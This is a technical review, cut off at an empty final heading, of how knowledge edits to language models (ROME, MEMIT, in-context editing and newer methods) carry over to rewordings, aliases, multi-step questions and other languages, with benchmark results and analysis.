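Researchers have tested edited models on questions at increasing distances from the edited sentence. The nearest questions reword the sentence. The next use another name for the subject or reverse the relation, followed by questions that need one step of inference and then questions that chain several facts. If recall items measure beliefs and edits change those beliefs, accuracy should fall with distance only about as fast as it does for unedited facts. In experiments from 2023, it fell much faster. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 score far higher on the same tests, but several do so by supplying the consequences along with the edit.

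### Rewordings and other question formats

Yao and colleagues compared ten editing methods on GPT-J. On CounterFact, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of edited items and 86.6% of paraphrases, while MEMIT's scores were 99.9% and 73.1%. The drop was smaller on zsRE, where ROME got 94.9% of paraphrases right. These scores are high, but Yao and colleagues note that researchers often make paraphrases by translating a question into another language and back, which changes only a few words.

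Edits carry over less well to bigger changes in question format. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called HalluEditBench in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they sampled about 2,000 Wikidata facts that the model got wrong and used seven methods to edit in the right answers. Then they asked about the same facts in rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Only in-context editing clearly improved on the unedited model's scores, while the other six methods raised them slightly or lowered them. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate store and applies one when a matching query arrives, had nearly the best efficacy but scored below the unedited model on every other format.

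Before editing, each model scored 0% on the recall items by construction, yet it answered some of the other questions about the same facts correctly. Guessing explains part of this, since a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck, but it explains much less of the success on rephrased questions. A model that fails one recall item may therefore still have the fact, and a researcher who relied on that item alone would miss it.

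### Other names and reversed relations

Yao and colleagues added their portability questions to zsRE. The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent. MEND uses a small trained network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a weight change, T-Patcher adds one neuron to the last layer for each edit, and IKE is a form of in-context editing that puts worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Rewording | Another name for the subject | Reversed relation | One further step |
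|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 49.2 | 73.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| T-Patcher | 95.0 | 96.7 | 33.6 | 3.1 |
| MEND | 97.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 94.9 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 87.2 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 99.9 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |

ROME and MEMIT do badly when the question uses another name for the subject, probably because an alias usually ends in a different token and so produces a different key. Fine-tuning and T-Patcher do much better, but probably because they make the model give the new answer to almost any similar question. On CounterFact, fine-tuning left only 1.0% of answers to neighboring questions unchanged, and T-Patcher left 8.4%. An editor that overgeneralizes this way will pass an alias test whether or not the model connects the two names.

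By contrast, Cohen and colleagues found accuracy of at least 86.8% on aliases in every RippleEdits setting, including for ROME. The most likely reason is that they only scored questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the model already linked each alias to the old fact. They also accepted the right answer anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens. If the choice of questions explains the high accuracy, much of the failure in the zsRE results comes from GPT-J not knowing the aliases before the edit.

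The reversed-relation scores are harder to interpret. ROME's update has no term that applies a new fact to the reversed question, so its score of 46.4% is surprisingly high. Some of the correct answers may not be due to the edit, and Yao and colleagues list no score for unedited GPT-J alongside ROME's. They conclude that most methods edit facts in only one direction.

IKE's 93.0% on reversed questions may not be a real exception, because the answer is the subject of the edited fact, and the model can copy that name from the prompt. On questions that need a further step, whose answers are not in the edited sentence, IKE scores 55.4%, less than three points above MEMIT. Scores were similar on a larger model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where IKE reached 59.0% on these questions and ROME 51.0%.

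### One step of inference: RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues test edits against six criteria. Their running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule, such as the symmetry of "sibling" | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact combined with a fact about its new object | Carminowe's profession is now a profession of Prince's siblings |
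| Compositionality II | A fact about another subject that leads to the edited one | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the same subject | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

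The edits come from three sets of Wikidata facts. The first contains 2,000 recent facts, which entered or changed in Wikidata within 250 days after July 2022. Another 1,000 are random facts, sampled evenly across ten levels of popularity. The last 1,000 concern popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. For the random and popular sets, Cohen and colleagues replaced the true object with another of the same type, so that the capital of France might become London. (Their abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but the three sets add up to 4,000.)

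They then wrote a sentence template and logical rules for each of 54 relations, and a program used these to generate the test questions. For Compositionality I, for example, the program turns every fact about the new object into a two-step question about the edited subject. The program produced 19 to 27 questions per edit, about 98,000 in all.

Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand and found that all of them made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. That check does not settle whether the expected answer is the only one the edit allows. In their example for relation specificity, the edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, and Prince's mother is expected to stay the same. But one of the logical rules they describe derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Either answer can be right, because siblings may share only one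 parent.

#### Results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked on the recall item, so every failure means that recall changed but the model failed another test. Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%.

Those averages can hide large differences between random and popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts, so a coherent edit has to change more. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL had nearly the same average on the random set (49.1%) and the popular set (49.6%), but logical generalization fell from 58.4% to 6.7% while preservation rose from 20% to 100%. Preservation counts as much in the average as each other criterion, though it has only about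 one question for every two edits.

Which method scores best also depends on the criterion. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% to 26.5%) but much lower on the two compositionality criteria (17.0% and 13.6%, against ROME's 37.9% and 37.7%). If the methods differed only in how thoroughly they changed a belief, one would expect the more thorough method to score higher on most of the belief's consequences.

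Relation specificity measures whether facts about the edited subject that should stay the same do so. On GPT-2 XL, it was 34.4% for MEND, 37.6% for ROME and 39.1% for MEMIT. The unedited model had answered all of these questions correctly, so with each method it lost more than 60% of its correct answers about the same subject. ROME's relation specificity is almost identical to its compositionality scores, which means that after a ROME edit the model was about as likely to be right about facts that should have stayed the same as about facts that should have changed.

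Cohen and colleagues manually classified 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and editing method. In at least 68% of the failures, the model did not give its old answer but gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or declined to answer, for example with "unknown". The edits therefore do not appear to change one association and leave related ones intact. With ROME on LLaMA (7 billion parameters), the old answer accounted for 20.5% of failures.

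The 68% figure calls for caution because the sample seems to include questions whose answers should have stayed the same. On those questions the old answer counts as correct, so it never appears among the failures. Among questions whose answers should have changed, the old answer must then be more common than the published shares suggest. Even so, many edits clearly disturbed related facts without updating them, which points to a fault in the edit more than in the recall item.

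Cohen and colleagues also tested in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. On the popular set, LLaMA scored 57.2% on logical generalization with in-context editing and 22.0% with ROME. On relation specificity, it scored 78.0% and 20.6%. LLaMA could therefore infer many of the consequences when the prompt contained the new fact, which weakens the explanation that it cannot draw such inferences.

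GPT-3, the largest model in the study at 175 billion parameters, averaged 82.8%, 90.3% and 77.7% on the recent, random and popular sets with in-context editing. It scored lowest on logical generalization, at 33.3%, 69.0% and 31.0%. In a sample of 100 of these questions, it declined to answer 49% of the time, against 28% for LLaMA. The benchmark counts this as failure, but "unknown" is a sensible reply to some questions about an imagined world where only one fact has changed.

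Weight editing also worked better in larger models. ROME's average accuracy rose as Cohen and colleagues moved from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The zsRE portability results are more mixed. Between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, ROME's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 44.6% on other names and from 46.4% to 49.0% on reversed relations, but it barely changed on questions that need a further step.

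### Chains of facts: MQuAKE

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of two to four Wikidata facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They sampled the chains from 37 relations and well-known entities, and kept only those whose facts GPT-J could recall one by one. For each chain, ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question that gives the first subject and asks for the last object.

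One chain begins with the film *WALL-E*. Its creator is Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar, which is headquartered in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in, the model should now answer "Beijing". It has to use both edited facts and an unedited one, that Watt worked for the university.

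The full set has 9,218 chains with invented edits, of which Zhong and colleagues used 3,000. The table shows results for GPT-J, in percent. The second column is the share of chains for which the edited model could recall every fact when asked about each one separately.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop question answered | Same, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
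| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The gap between the second and third columns is the strongest result here. After a MEMIT edit, GPT-J could state all the facts for 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of the questions that combine them, even though a question counted as correct if the model got any one of its three versions right. Missing facts cannot explain this gap, and a general weakness at combining facts explains only part of it, since unedited GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions.

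Writing out the intermediate steps raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, but even with written steps the best method failed four times out of five. The gain makes sense because a written step such as "the creator of *WALL-E* is James Watt" is itself a recall item, and the edit changed recall. The new fact is then in the model's own text, much as it would be in the prompt with in-context editing. The gain is also what one would expect if models store facts more like separate sentences than like a map.

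Zhong and colleagues also tested 1,868 chains with real changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. They found these changes by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. ROME and MEMIT both recalled 100% of the edits but answered 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly. With written steps, ROME reached 11.3% and MEMIT 4.8%. MEND scored 16.0% without written steps and 38.2% with them. Zhong and colleagues guess that MEND did better because it happens to suit certain relations, such as "head of state".

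The paper's alternative, MeLLo, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edited facts as sentences in an external memory. The model splits the question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each, looks up the closest stored fact and corrects the draft if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the questions with invented edits when the memory held the edits for one chain, and 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 52.1% and 30.9%.

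HalluEditBench extends the test to six steps. In-context editing helped marginally, but the other methods mostly left models worse at multi-step questions than before the edit. The unedited models got all the single-step questions wrong but answered some of the longer ones correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized those answers directly, but some answers may also have been right by chance. A model that names the wrong chief scientist of a company may still name the right country of birth, because many scientists come from the same few countries. In either case, a correct answer to a multi-step question doesn't prove that the model used the intermediate facts.

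### Newer models and methods

These results are old, and GPT-J is very weak by the standards of late 2026, but using a stronger base model has not fixed the problem for weight editing, at least up to 8 billion parameters. In *EchoEdit*, Shi, Huang and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and tested it on a revised version of MQuAKE's invented edits. MEMIT scored 7.1%, almost the same as on GPT-J, and AlphaEdit scored 7.4%.

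On MQuAKE's real changes, MEMIT reached 45.3% with Llama 3.1, up from almost nothing with GPT-J. This score may overstate the effect of editing, because Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, after the changes in question, and may have learned the new facts in ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues had left the newer of their two models out of this test for the same reason.

Other recent methods try to spread an edit on purpose, and they do so in quite different ways.

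#### Editing the consequences too

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChainEdit as a method that finds logical rules in Wikidata and keeps those that the language model also recognizes. It then applies the rules to each edit and also inserts the derived facts. When an edit changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump, a rule that links presidents to first ladies adds a second edit, which changes the first lady from Jill Biden to Melania Trump.

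Huang and colleagues build on this with a method called JNO. For each edit, it collects derived facts that should change and nearby facts that should stay, such as the capital of the United States. It then chooses the new values for the edited fact and all the derived facts together, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i}-\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i}(1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

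As in ROME, kᵢ is the key for fact i, vᵢ its planned value and W the weight matrix. The first term makes each value produce its new object. The second keeps each value close to what the layer already returns, more strictly when dᵢ is large, which means the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of some fact that should stay. The third pulls two values together when their keys are close (large sᵢⱼ), because one matrix cannot easily map similar keys to very different values. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. If the planned values still fail to produce the right objects, JNO does not apply the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests.

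The table shows results, in percent, for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on 839 edits from the popular set of RippleEdits. "Composition" combines the two compositionality criteria.

| Method | Efficacy | Logical generalization | Composition | Aliases | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
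| ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO loses about three points of efficacy but improves on every other measure. But every method in this comparison received the derived facts as additional edits, including ROME and AlphaEdit, which were not designed for that. This probably explains why ChainEdit, whose main idea is to supply those facts, scores only slightly higher than plain AlphaEdit.

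Huang and colleagues also ran five older methods on GPT-J with the target fact alone and scored the results on their own sets of nearby facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed came out right, but the edits also turned 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. Together, the two figures suggest that the edits spread to nearby facts indiscriminately, although the first figure alone would be decent evidence that edits carry over to their consequences.

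Scores on "RippleEdits" also vary widely between research groups. For AlphaEdit on the popular set, Shi and colleagues report 8.2% with Llama 3.1, while Huang and colleagues report 41.4% to 62.6% with Llama 3, depending on the criterion. The two models are closely related, so most of the difference must come from the procedure. The extra edits are one possible cause.

#### Answering through an outside graph

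EchoEdit, the method Shi and colleagues propose, works outside the model to handle an edit's consequences. It takes the part of a knowledge graph around the edited fact, prompts the language model for further related facts, and generates rules for updating the graph. A planner, trained to imitate a larger model such as GPT-4o, splits each question into steps. At each step, the system looks up one answer in the graph and generates another from a prompt containing the edit. If the two answers differ, a separate component chooses between them.

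With Llama 3.1, the full method scored 68.6% on MQuAKE's invented edits, 89.4% on its real changes, and 53.1% and 53.7% on the popular and random sets of RippleEdits. When Shi and colleagues removed the graph, the two MQuAKE scores fell to 32.8% and 41.9%. Removing the planner lowered them less, to 56.5% and 78.9%.

#### Training on unrelated preferences

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) took a third approach, called GLIME, which applies edits one after another. During each edit, it also trains the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, using general examples unrelated to the edited facts. It also trains the model again on a few earlier edits and removes any part of the weight change that would interfere with them.

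Jung and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 with the 3,000-chain version of a corrected MQuAKE and tested it after the last edit. With GLIME, the model gave the new answer to 83.0% of recall items and 80.0% of rewordings, and scored 18.4% on multi-hop questions. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 60.4%, 51.4% and 7.9%. The study also used multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, with the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain" as options. The model chose the new answer 63.3% of the time with GLIME and 43.4% with AlphaEdit.

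### Better beliefs or better scores

Whether these gains are evidence about belief depends on how each method produces them. When ChainEdit or JNO inserts "the first lady is Melania Trump" as a separate edit, a later question about the first lady is another efficacy test, because it measures whether that second edit worked. The model can answer it correctly without inferring the first lady's identity from the original edit.

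Huang and colleagues say that they used none of the benchmark's questions or answers to construct the derived facts, apart from the edit request itself. That rules out the crudest form of cheating. But their rules come from Wikidata, as the benchmark's questions do, and cover the same kinds of consequence, so some derived facts will probably match a test question anyway. A stricter test would hold out some consequences, or better still some whole kinds of consequence, and score only those. Huang and colleagues suggest holding out facts themselves, and they also explain why success there isn't guaranteed. Let C be the set of facts used for an edit and u a consequence outside it. Two edits, f₁ and f₂, can agree on every fact in C,

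$$f_1(k_c)=f_2(k_c)\ \text{ for all } c\in C, \qquad \text{while}\qquad f_1(k_u)\neq f_2(k_u)$$

Nothing in the training data then favors the edit that gets u right. PropMEND, which they list among methods that promote propagation, has the same problem. It trains its editor in advance to produce updates that spread. An editor that learned from questions about spouses and birthplaces might have learned to change beliefs, or only to change answers on those topics.

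JNO's lead over AlphaEdit can't come from having more derived facts, because all the methods in the comparison had the same ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the term that coordinates related values, logical generalization fell from 72.1% to 61.2% and composition from 58.2% to 47.4%, close to AlphaEdit's scores. JNO is therefore better at inserting a group of related facts without damage, which is useful in practice but different from a model deriving those facts from an edit on its own.

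EchoEdit's results are even weaker evidence about a belief inside the model, because the model's weights never change and the outside graph provides many of the answers. They do show that a model of this size can complete most chains when something else keeps track of the facts. Impossible or badly written questions are therefore a less likely explanation for the low scores of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

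GLIME is the most informative case, since its extra training data contains no consequences of the edits. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment without the preference training. Recall barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.6%, and accuracy on rewordings fell only to 74.5%, but the multiple-choice score dropped from 63.3% to 1.4%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so ignorance of the new fact can't explain a score that low. Either the model almost always picked a wrong option, or it had stopped answering such questions in a usable form. The second seems more likely, because general training on good responses restored the score.

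If so, the preference training mostly preserved the model's ability to answer questions of that type and did not give it a firmer belief. Scores on the recall items hardly differed. The multi-hop score rose by much less, from 11.2% to 18.4%, although the model could now give the new answer for more than 80% of edited items.

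## Tests in other languages

Paraphrase tests are weak convergent evidence because a reworded question usually keeps the subject's name and many of the other words. Translation removes most of that overlap. "The Louvre is in the city of" and its Chinese translation test recall of the same fact, but they may not share any tokens, and the model has to answer the translation in Chinese. If an edit made in English also changes the Chinese answer, shared wording can't explain the change.

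The strength of the test depends on the language. German uses the Latin alphabet and usually keeps the spelling "Michael Jordan", so the German question shares some text with the English one. Hindi, Urdu and Chinese normally use another script for the name.

Researchers often assume that multilingual models store facts in an interlingua, a single internal form for every language. If so, and an English edit changes the stored fact, the Hindi answer should change about as much as it would after an edit made in Hindi. The comparison with the Hindi edit matters because a model may be bad at Hindi.

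### From English to Chinese

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, ran the first such test on generative models. Xu and colleagues had introduced the task earlier with mBERT, an older model built for analyzing text. Wang's team translated part of zsRE into Chinese with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and human translators corrected about 6% of the 1,037 test items. The table shows the results of editing Chinese-LLaMA-Plus, a 7-billion-parameter model, in English. F1 measures the token overlap between the model's answer and the expected one.

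| Method | English rewordings: F1 | English rewordings: exact match | Chinese rewordings: F1 | Chinese rewordings: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 18.4 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 0.1 |
| ROME | 94.6 | 87.9 | 26.7 | 6.8 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 82.0 | 28.3 | 6.8 |
| IKE (in-context) | 99.2 | 98.4 | 93.0 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning almost never produced the new answer in either language, yet it scored 22.1 on F1 in Chinese. ROME's 26.7 is barely better than that failed edit's score, so exact match is the more informative measure. When Wang and colleagues made the ROME edits in Chinese instead, exact match on Chinese rewordings was 39.9%. The model's weaker Chinese could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 87.9% and 6.8%. The other 33 points come from editing in English instead of Chinese.

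Unintended changes carried over between English and Chinese more easily than the new facts did. After ROME edits in English, the model gave exactly its old answer to 81.5% of unrelated questions in English but only 67.6% in Chinese.

In-context editing did far better, so this model can connect an English statement with a Chinese question about the same thing. But the new answer is in the prompt and the model only has to translate it, so the result doesn't show that the model stores each fact once for both languages.

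Banerjee, Halder and colleagues ran the native-edit comparison in more languages in *Breaking Boundaries* (2024). They translated about 550 CounterFact edits with Google Translate and counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected words. With ROME on TowerInstruct, another 7-billion-parameter model, edits made in German, Spanish, Italian or French produced correct answers on 82% to 87% of recall items in the same language. English edits produced correct answers on 45% to 51% of the same items.

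Much of this apparent language barrier disappears when the questions are reworded. On reworded German questions, German edits scored 27% and English edits 25%. In French the figures were 31% and 28%, and the largest gap was in Italian, at 35% and 23%. Much of the advantage of editing in the test language was therefore tied to the exact sentence used for the edit. A German edit that changes the model's response to only one German sentence is hardly better evidence of a changed belief than an English edit that doesn't change that response.

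For Tamil and Kannada, Banerjee and colleagues used models specialized in each language. Edits made in English almost never worked in these languages (0% or 1% of CounterFact items). Edits made in Tamil or Kannada worked for only 12% to 48% of items, so those results partly reflect how hard the models were to edit at all.

### English edits in five languages

The most detailed study so far is a 2026 paper by Verma and colleagues. They edited Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion) in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, using multilingual versions of CounterFact and zsRE, and tested each edit in all five languages. With AlphaEdit, they made edits in batches of 50.

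The next table gives their AlphaEdit results for Llama 3.1 on CounterFact. Efficacy here uses the lenient formula. The other two columns give the factor by which the edit multiplied the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's, converted from the paper's average log-ratios.

| Language of the question | Efficacy after English edit (%) | Ratio multiplied by, English edit | Ratio multiplied by, native edit |
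|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| German | 89.6 | 102 | 8.0 |
| Hindi | 58.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Urdu | 54.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The ratios suggest that the edit did almost nothing in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, even though the efficacy scores are above half. Efficacy is a lenient test, and a model that can hardly tell the old answer from the new one in Urdu would pass it about half the time without any edit. Verma and colleagues list no scores for the unedited models for comparison.

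Native edits were also weak in those three languages, and one made in Urdu only doubled the ratio. They still did better than the English edits, so the failure to transfer is real, but the 2,600-fold change in English is the wrong standard for judging it. In German, by contrast, the English edit changed the ratio far more than a German edit did, which is hard to explain if the model stores an entirely separate copy of each fact for German.

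After ROME edits made in English, efficacy on CounterFact was 50.8% in English and 72.6% in German. German was also higher on zsRE (82.8% to 76.1%). An edit should not work better in a language it was not made in. The most likely explanation is that ROME barely worked in this setup. It multiplied the ratio by only 1.3 in English and 1.5 in German, so German probably scored well on the lenient test before any edit.

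Gemma 3 is an exception in the other direction, because English AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact moved its Hindi, Urdu and Chinese ratios more than native edits did. This could be real transfer, but the ratio also rises when an edit damages the old answer. On zsRE, the same method slightly lowered the English ratio, so the edits to Gemma were at least unstable.

### Where the update goes

To explain the failures, Verma and colleagues follow ROME's update through the edited layer. Let k₁ be the key that ROME computes for the English name and k₂ the key for the same name in another language. If the edit changes the layer's output for k₁ by r₁, it changes the output for k₂ by αr₁, where α is the ratio ρ from the first section, with k₂ as the second key. They call this share of the update "key-space propagation".

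In Llama 3.1, α for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 and was 0.21 at layer 20, the layer edited with ROME. For Hindi and Urdu, α stayed below 0.08 in every layer. At layer 20, it was 0.086 for Chinese, 0.015 for Urdu and 0.025 for Hindi, so a Hindi question received about a fortieth of the English change.

They attribute this ordering mainly to differences in grammar, such as word order. Hindi and Urdu are useful for checking this because they share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. With ROME, a Hindi edit raised the average log-ratio in Urdu by 0.07, compared with 1.12 for an Urdu edit. An Urdu edit raised it in Hindi by 0.08, compared with 0.73 for a Hindi edit. Script therefore seems to matter more here than grammar. With AlphaEdit, by contrast, Hindi edits moved Urdu answers as much as Urdu edits did, but so did Chinese edits, so the closeness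 of Hindi and Urdu can't be the reason.

#### The direction of the change

Even a full-strength update may push the other language's output in the wrong direction. Let r₂ be the change that a native edit would make at k₂. Verma and colleagues split it into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_2=\gamma r_1+r_2^{\perp}$$

The English edit delivers αr₁, so the gap between what a native edit would do and what the English edit does is g = r₂ − αr₁. Relative to the size of the English change, its squared length is

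$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=\underbrace{(\gamma-\alpha)^2}_{\text{parallel mismatch}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}}_{\text{orthogonal mismatch}}$$

The German averages at layer 20 can be drawn on a map, with the English change as an arrow one unit long pointing east. A German edit would move the German output 0.470 units east and 0.913 units north. The English edit moves it 0.212 units east and not at all north, which leaves it 0.258 units short to the east and 0.913 short to the north. The squared gap is 0.258² + 0.913² = 0.067 + 0.834, or about 0.90, and the northward part accounts for 93% of it. If the German key had received exactly the ideal share of the update, 0.470, the length of the gap would have fallen only from 0.95 to 0.91.

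Choosing a better layer shrinks the orthogonal part but doesn't remove it. For 82 facts, the researchers picked the layer with the smallest mismatch separately for each fact and language. The average ratio of the length of r₂^⊥ to that of r₁ fell from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80. The researchers also couldn't predict the missing direction from the English edit. Given r₁, three kinds of statistical model explained at most 3.6% of the variation in r₂ at layer 20.

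Verma and colleagues conclude that the orthogonal mismatch is the main obstacle to transfer. It is the largest term in their formula, but the largest term does not necessarily determine the model's answer. The mismatch has a length of 0.91 for German and 0.88 for Urdu, yet English AlphaEdit edits worked well in German and hardly at all in Urdu. The relative gap also correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22, depending on the language) with the loss from editing in English instead of in the target language.

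A control within English raises a further doubt. For 21 facts, they computed the same mismatch for other ways of asking about the edited fact:

| Form of the question | Length of r₂^⊥ relative to r₁ |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| English, relation reversed | 0.83 |
| German translation | 0.83 |
| Urdu translation | 0.92 |
| Hindi translation | 0.94 |
| Chinese translation | 1.03 |

An English paraphrase already produces most of the mismatch, and reversing the relation in English produces as much as translating into German. Yet edits usually carry over to English paraphrases. This could be because many different value vectors make a model give the same answer, and gradient descent finds just one of them. Missing the native edit's vector r₂ would then matter less than the formula suggests. The additional mismatch for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese is still meaningful, averaging 0.25 above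 the paraphrase (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.32).

#### Realigning the languages

If mismatched keys cause the failures, making the keys more similar should reduce them. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 of the model to represent the same subject similarly in different languages, and also trained on Wikipedia text to preserve the model's general abilities. They then repeated the English ROME edits on CounterFact. Each cell below shows the value before and after this training.

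| Language | Share received, α | Ideal share, γ | Orthogonal part | Efficacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6 → 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6 → 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7 → 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6 → 39.5 |

The training changed the keys as intended but left the orthogonal part about as large as before. In all four languages, the share received went from below the ideal to well above it, so the parallel mismatch grew. By the formula, the total gap for Urdu rose from 0.90 to 0.99, yet efficacy in Urdu rose by more than 12 points. Some of that gain may be unrelated to transfer, because ROME's efficacy in English also rose, from 50.8% to 63.6%.

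With AlphaEdit, the realigned model did slightly better in German but lost 6 or 7 points each in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Realignment also lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points. So similar keys are not enough for transfer, but the experiment does not show that the orthogonal part is what still prevents it.

### Editing each language separately

Translated benchmarks tend to favor subjects that are well known in English. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 edits in Chinese, with help from DeepSeek-R1, and then matched them with English versions. After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) scored 63.2% on the Chinese recall items and 19.6% on the English ones. After English edits, it scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese.

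The baseline probably differs between the languages, so this may not mean that facts transfer more easily from English to Chinese than the other way. Hu and colleagues report no scores for an unedited model, but they do report scores for PMET, an editing method that seems to have had almost no effect on Llama 3. Whichever language they edited, the PMET-edited model scored about 42% or 43% in Chinese and just under 20% in English. If the unedited model's scores are roughly the same, MEMIT's edits transferred almost nothing in either direction.

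Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes themselves. The cosine similarity between the Chinese and English changes was between 0.027 and 0.042, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They infer that the model keeps its knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces. The similarity of two weight changes is a poor guide to this, however. In the simplest case, where each change is a value vector u multiplied by a key vector w, the cosine is a product:

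$$\cos(u_1w_1^{T},\,u_2w_2^{T})=\cos(u_1,u_2)\,\cos(w_1,w_2)$$

If the values have a cosine of 0.3 and the keys have a cosine of 0.1, the product is 0.03. Two edits can therefore look unrelated because the names have different keys, even if the new values overlap considerably.

When Hu and colleagues edited in English and Chinese together, the weight change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. MEMIT would produce this result if the keys for the two languages barely overlap, so it is not independent evidence that facts are stored separately in each language.

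Adding the languages' weight changes together stops working with more languages. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited 700 facts in each of 12 languages and tried several ways of combining the weight changes. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1, adding the 12 changes reduced the average of efficacy, paraphrase generalization, specificity and portability to zero. Dividing the sum by 12 raised the average to 46.2%. If each language's edit had occupied its own subspace, adding them should have been harmless. The collapse suggests that the keys overlap and that the same change was applied many times, which is plausible because nine of the 12 languages use the Latin alphabet.

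The best method for this model scored 59.6%, compared with 63.9% when Lee and colleagues edited and tested one language at a time. The method calculates each language's change while taking the keys of all 12 languages into account, then adds the changes. This is algebraically equivalent to giving MEMIT every translation in one batch. The method is practical for correcting a fact in many languages, but every tested language receives its own edit, so success is not evidence that one edit changes a fact shared across languages.

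### A language-bound fact or a language-bound edit?

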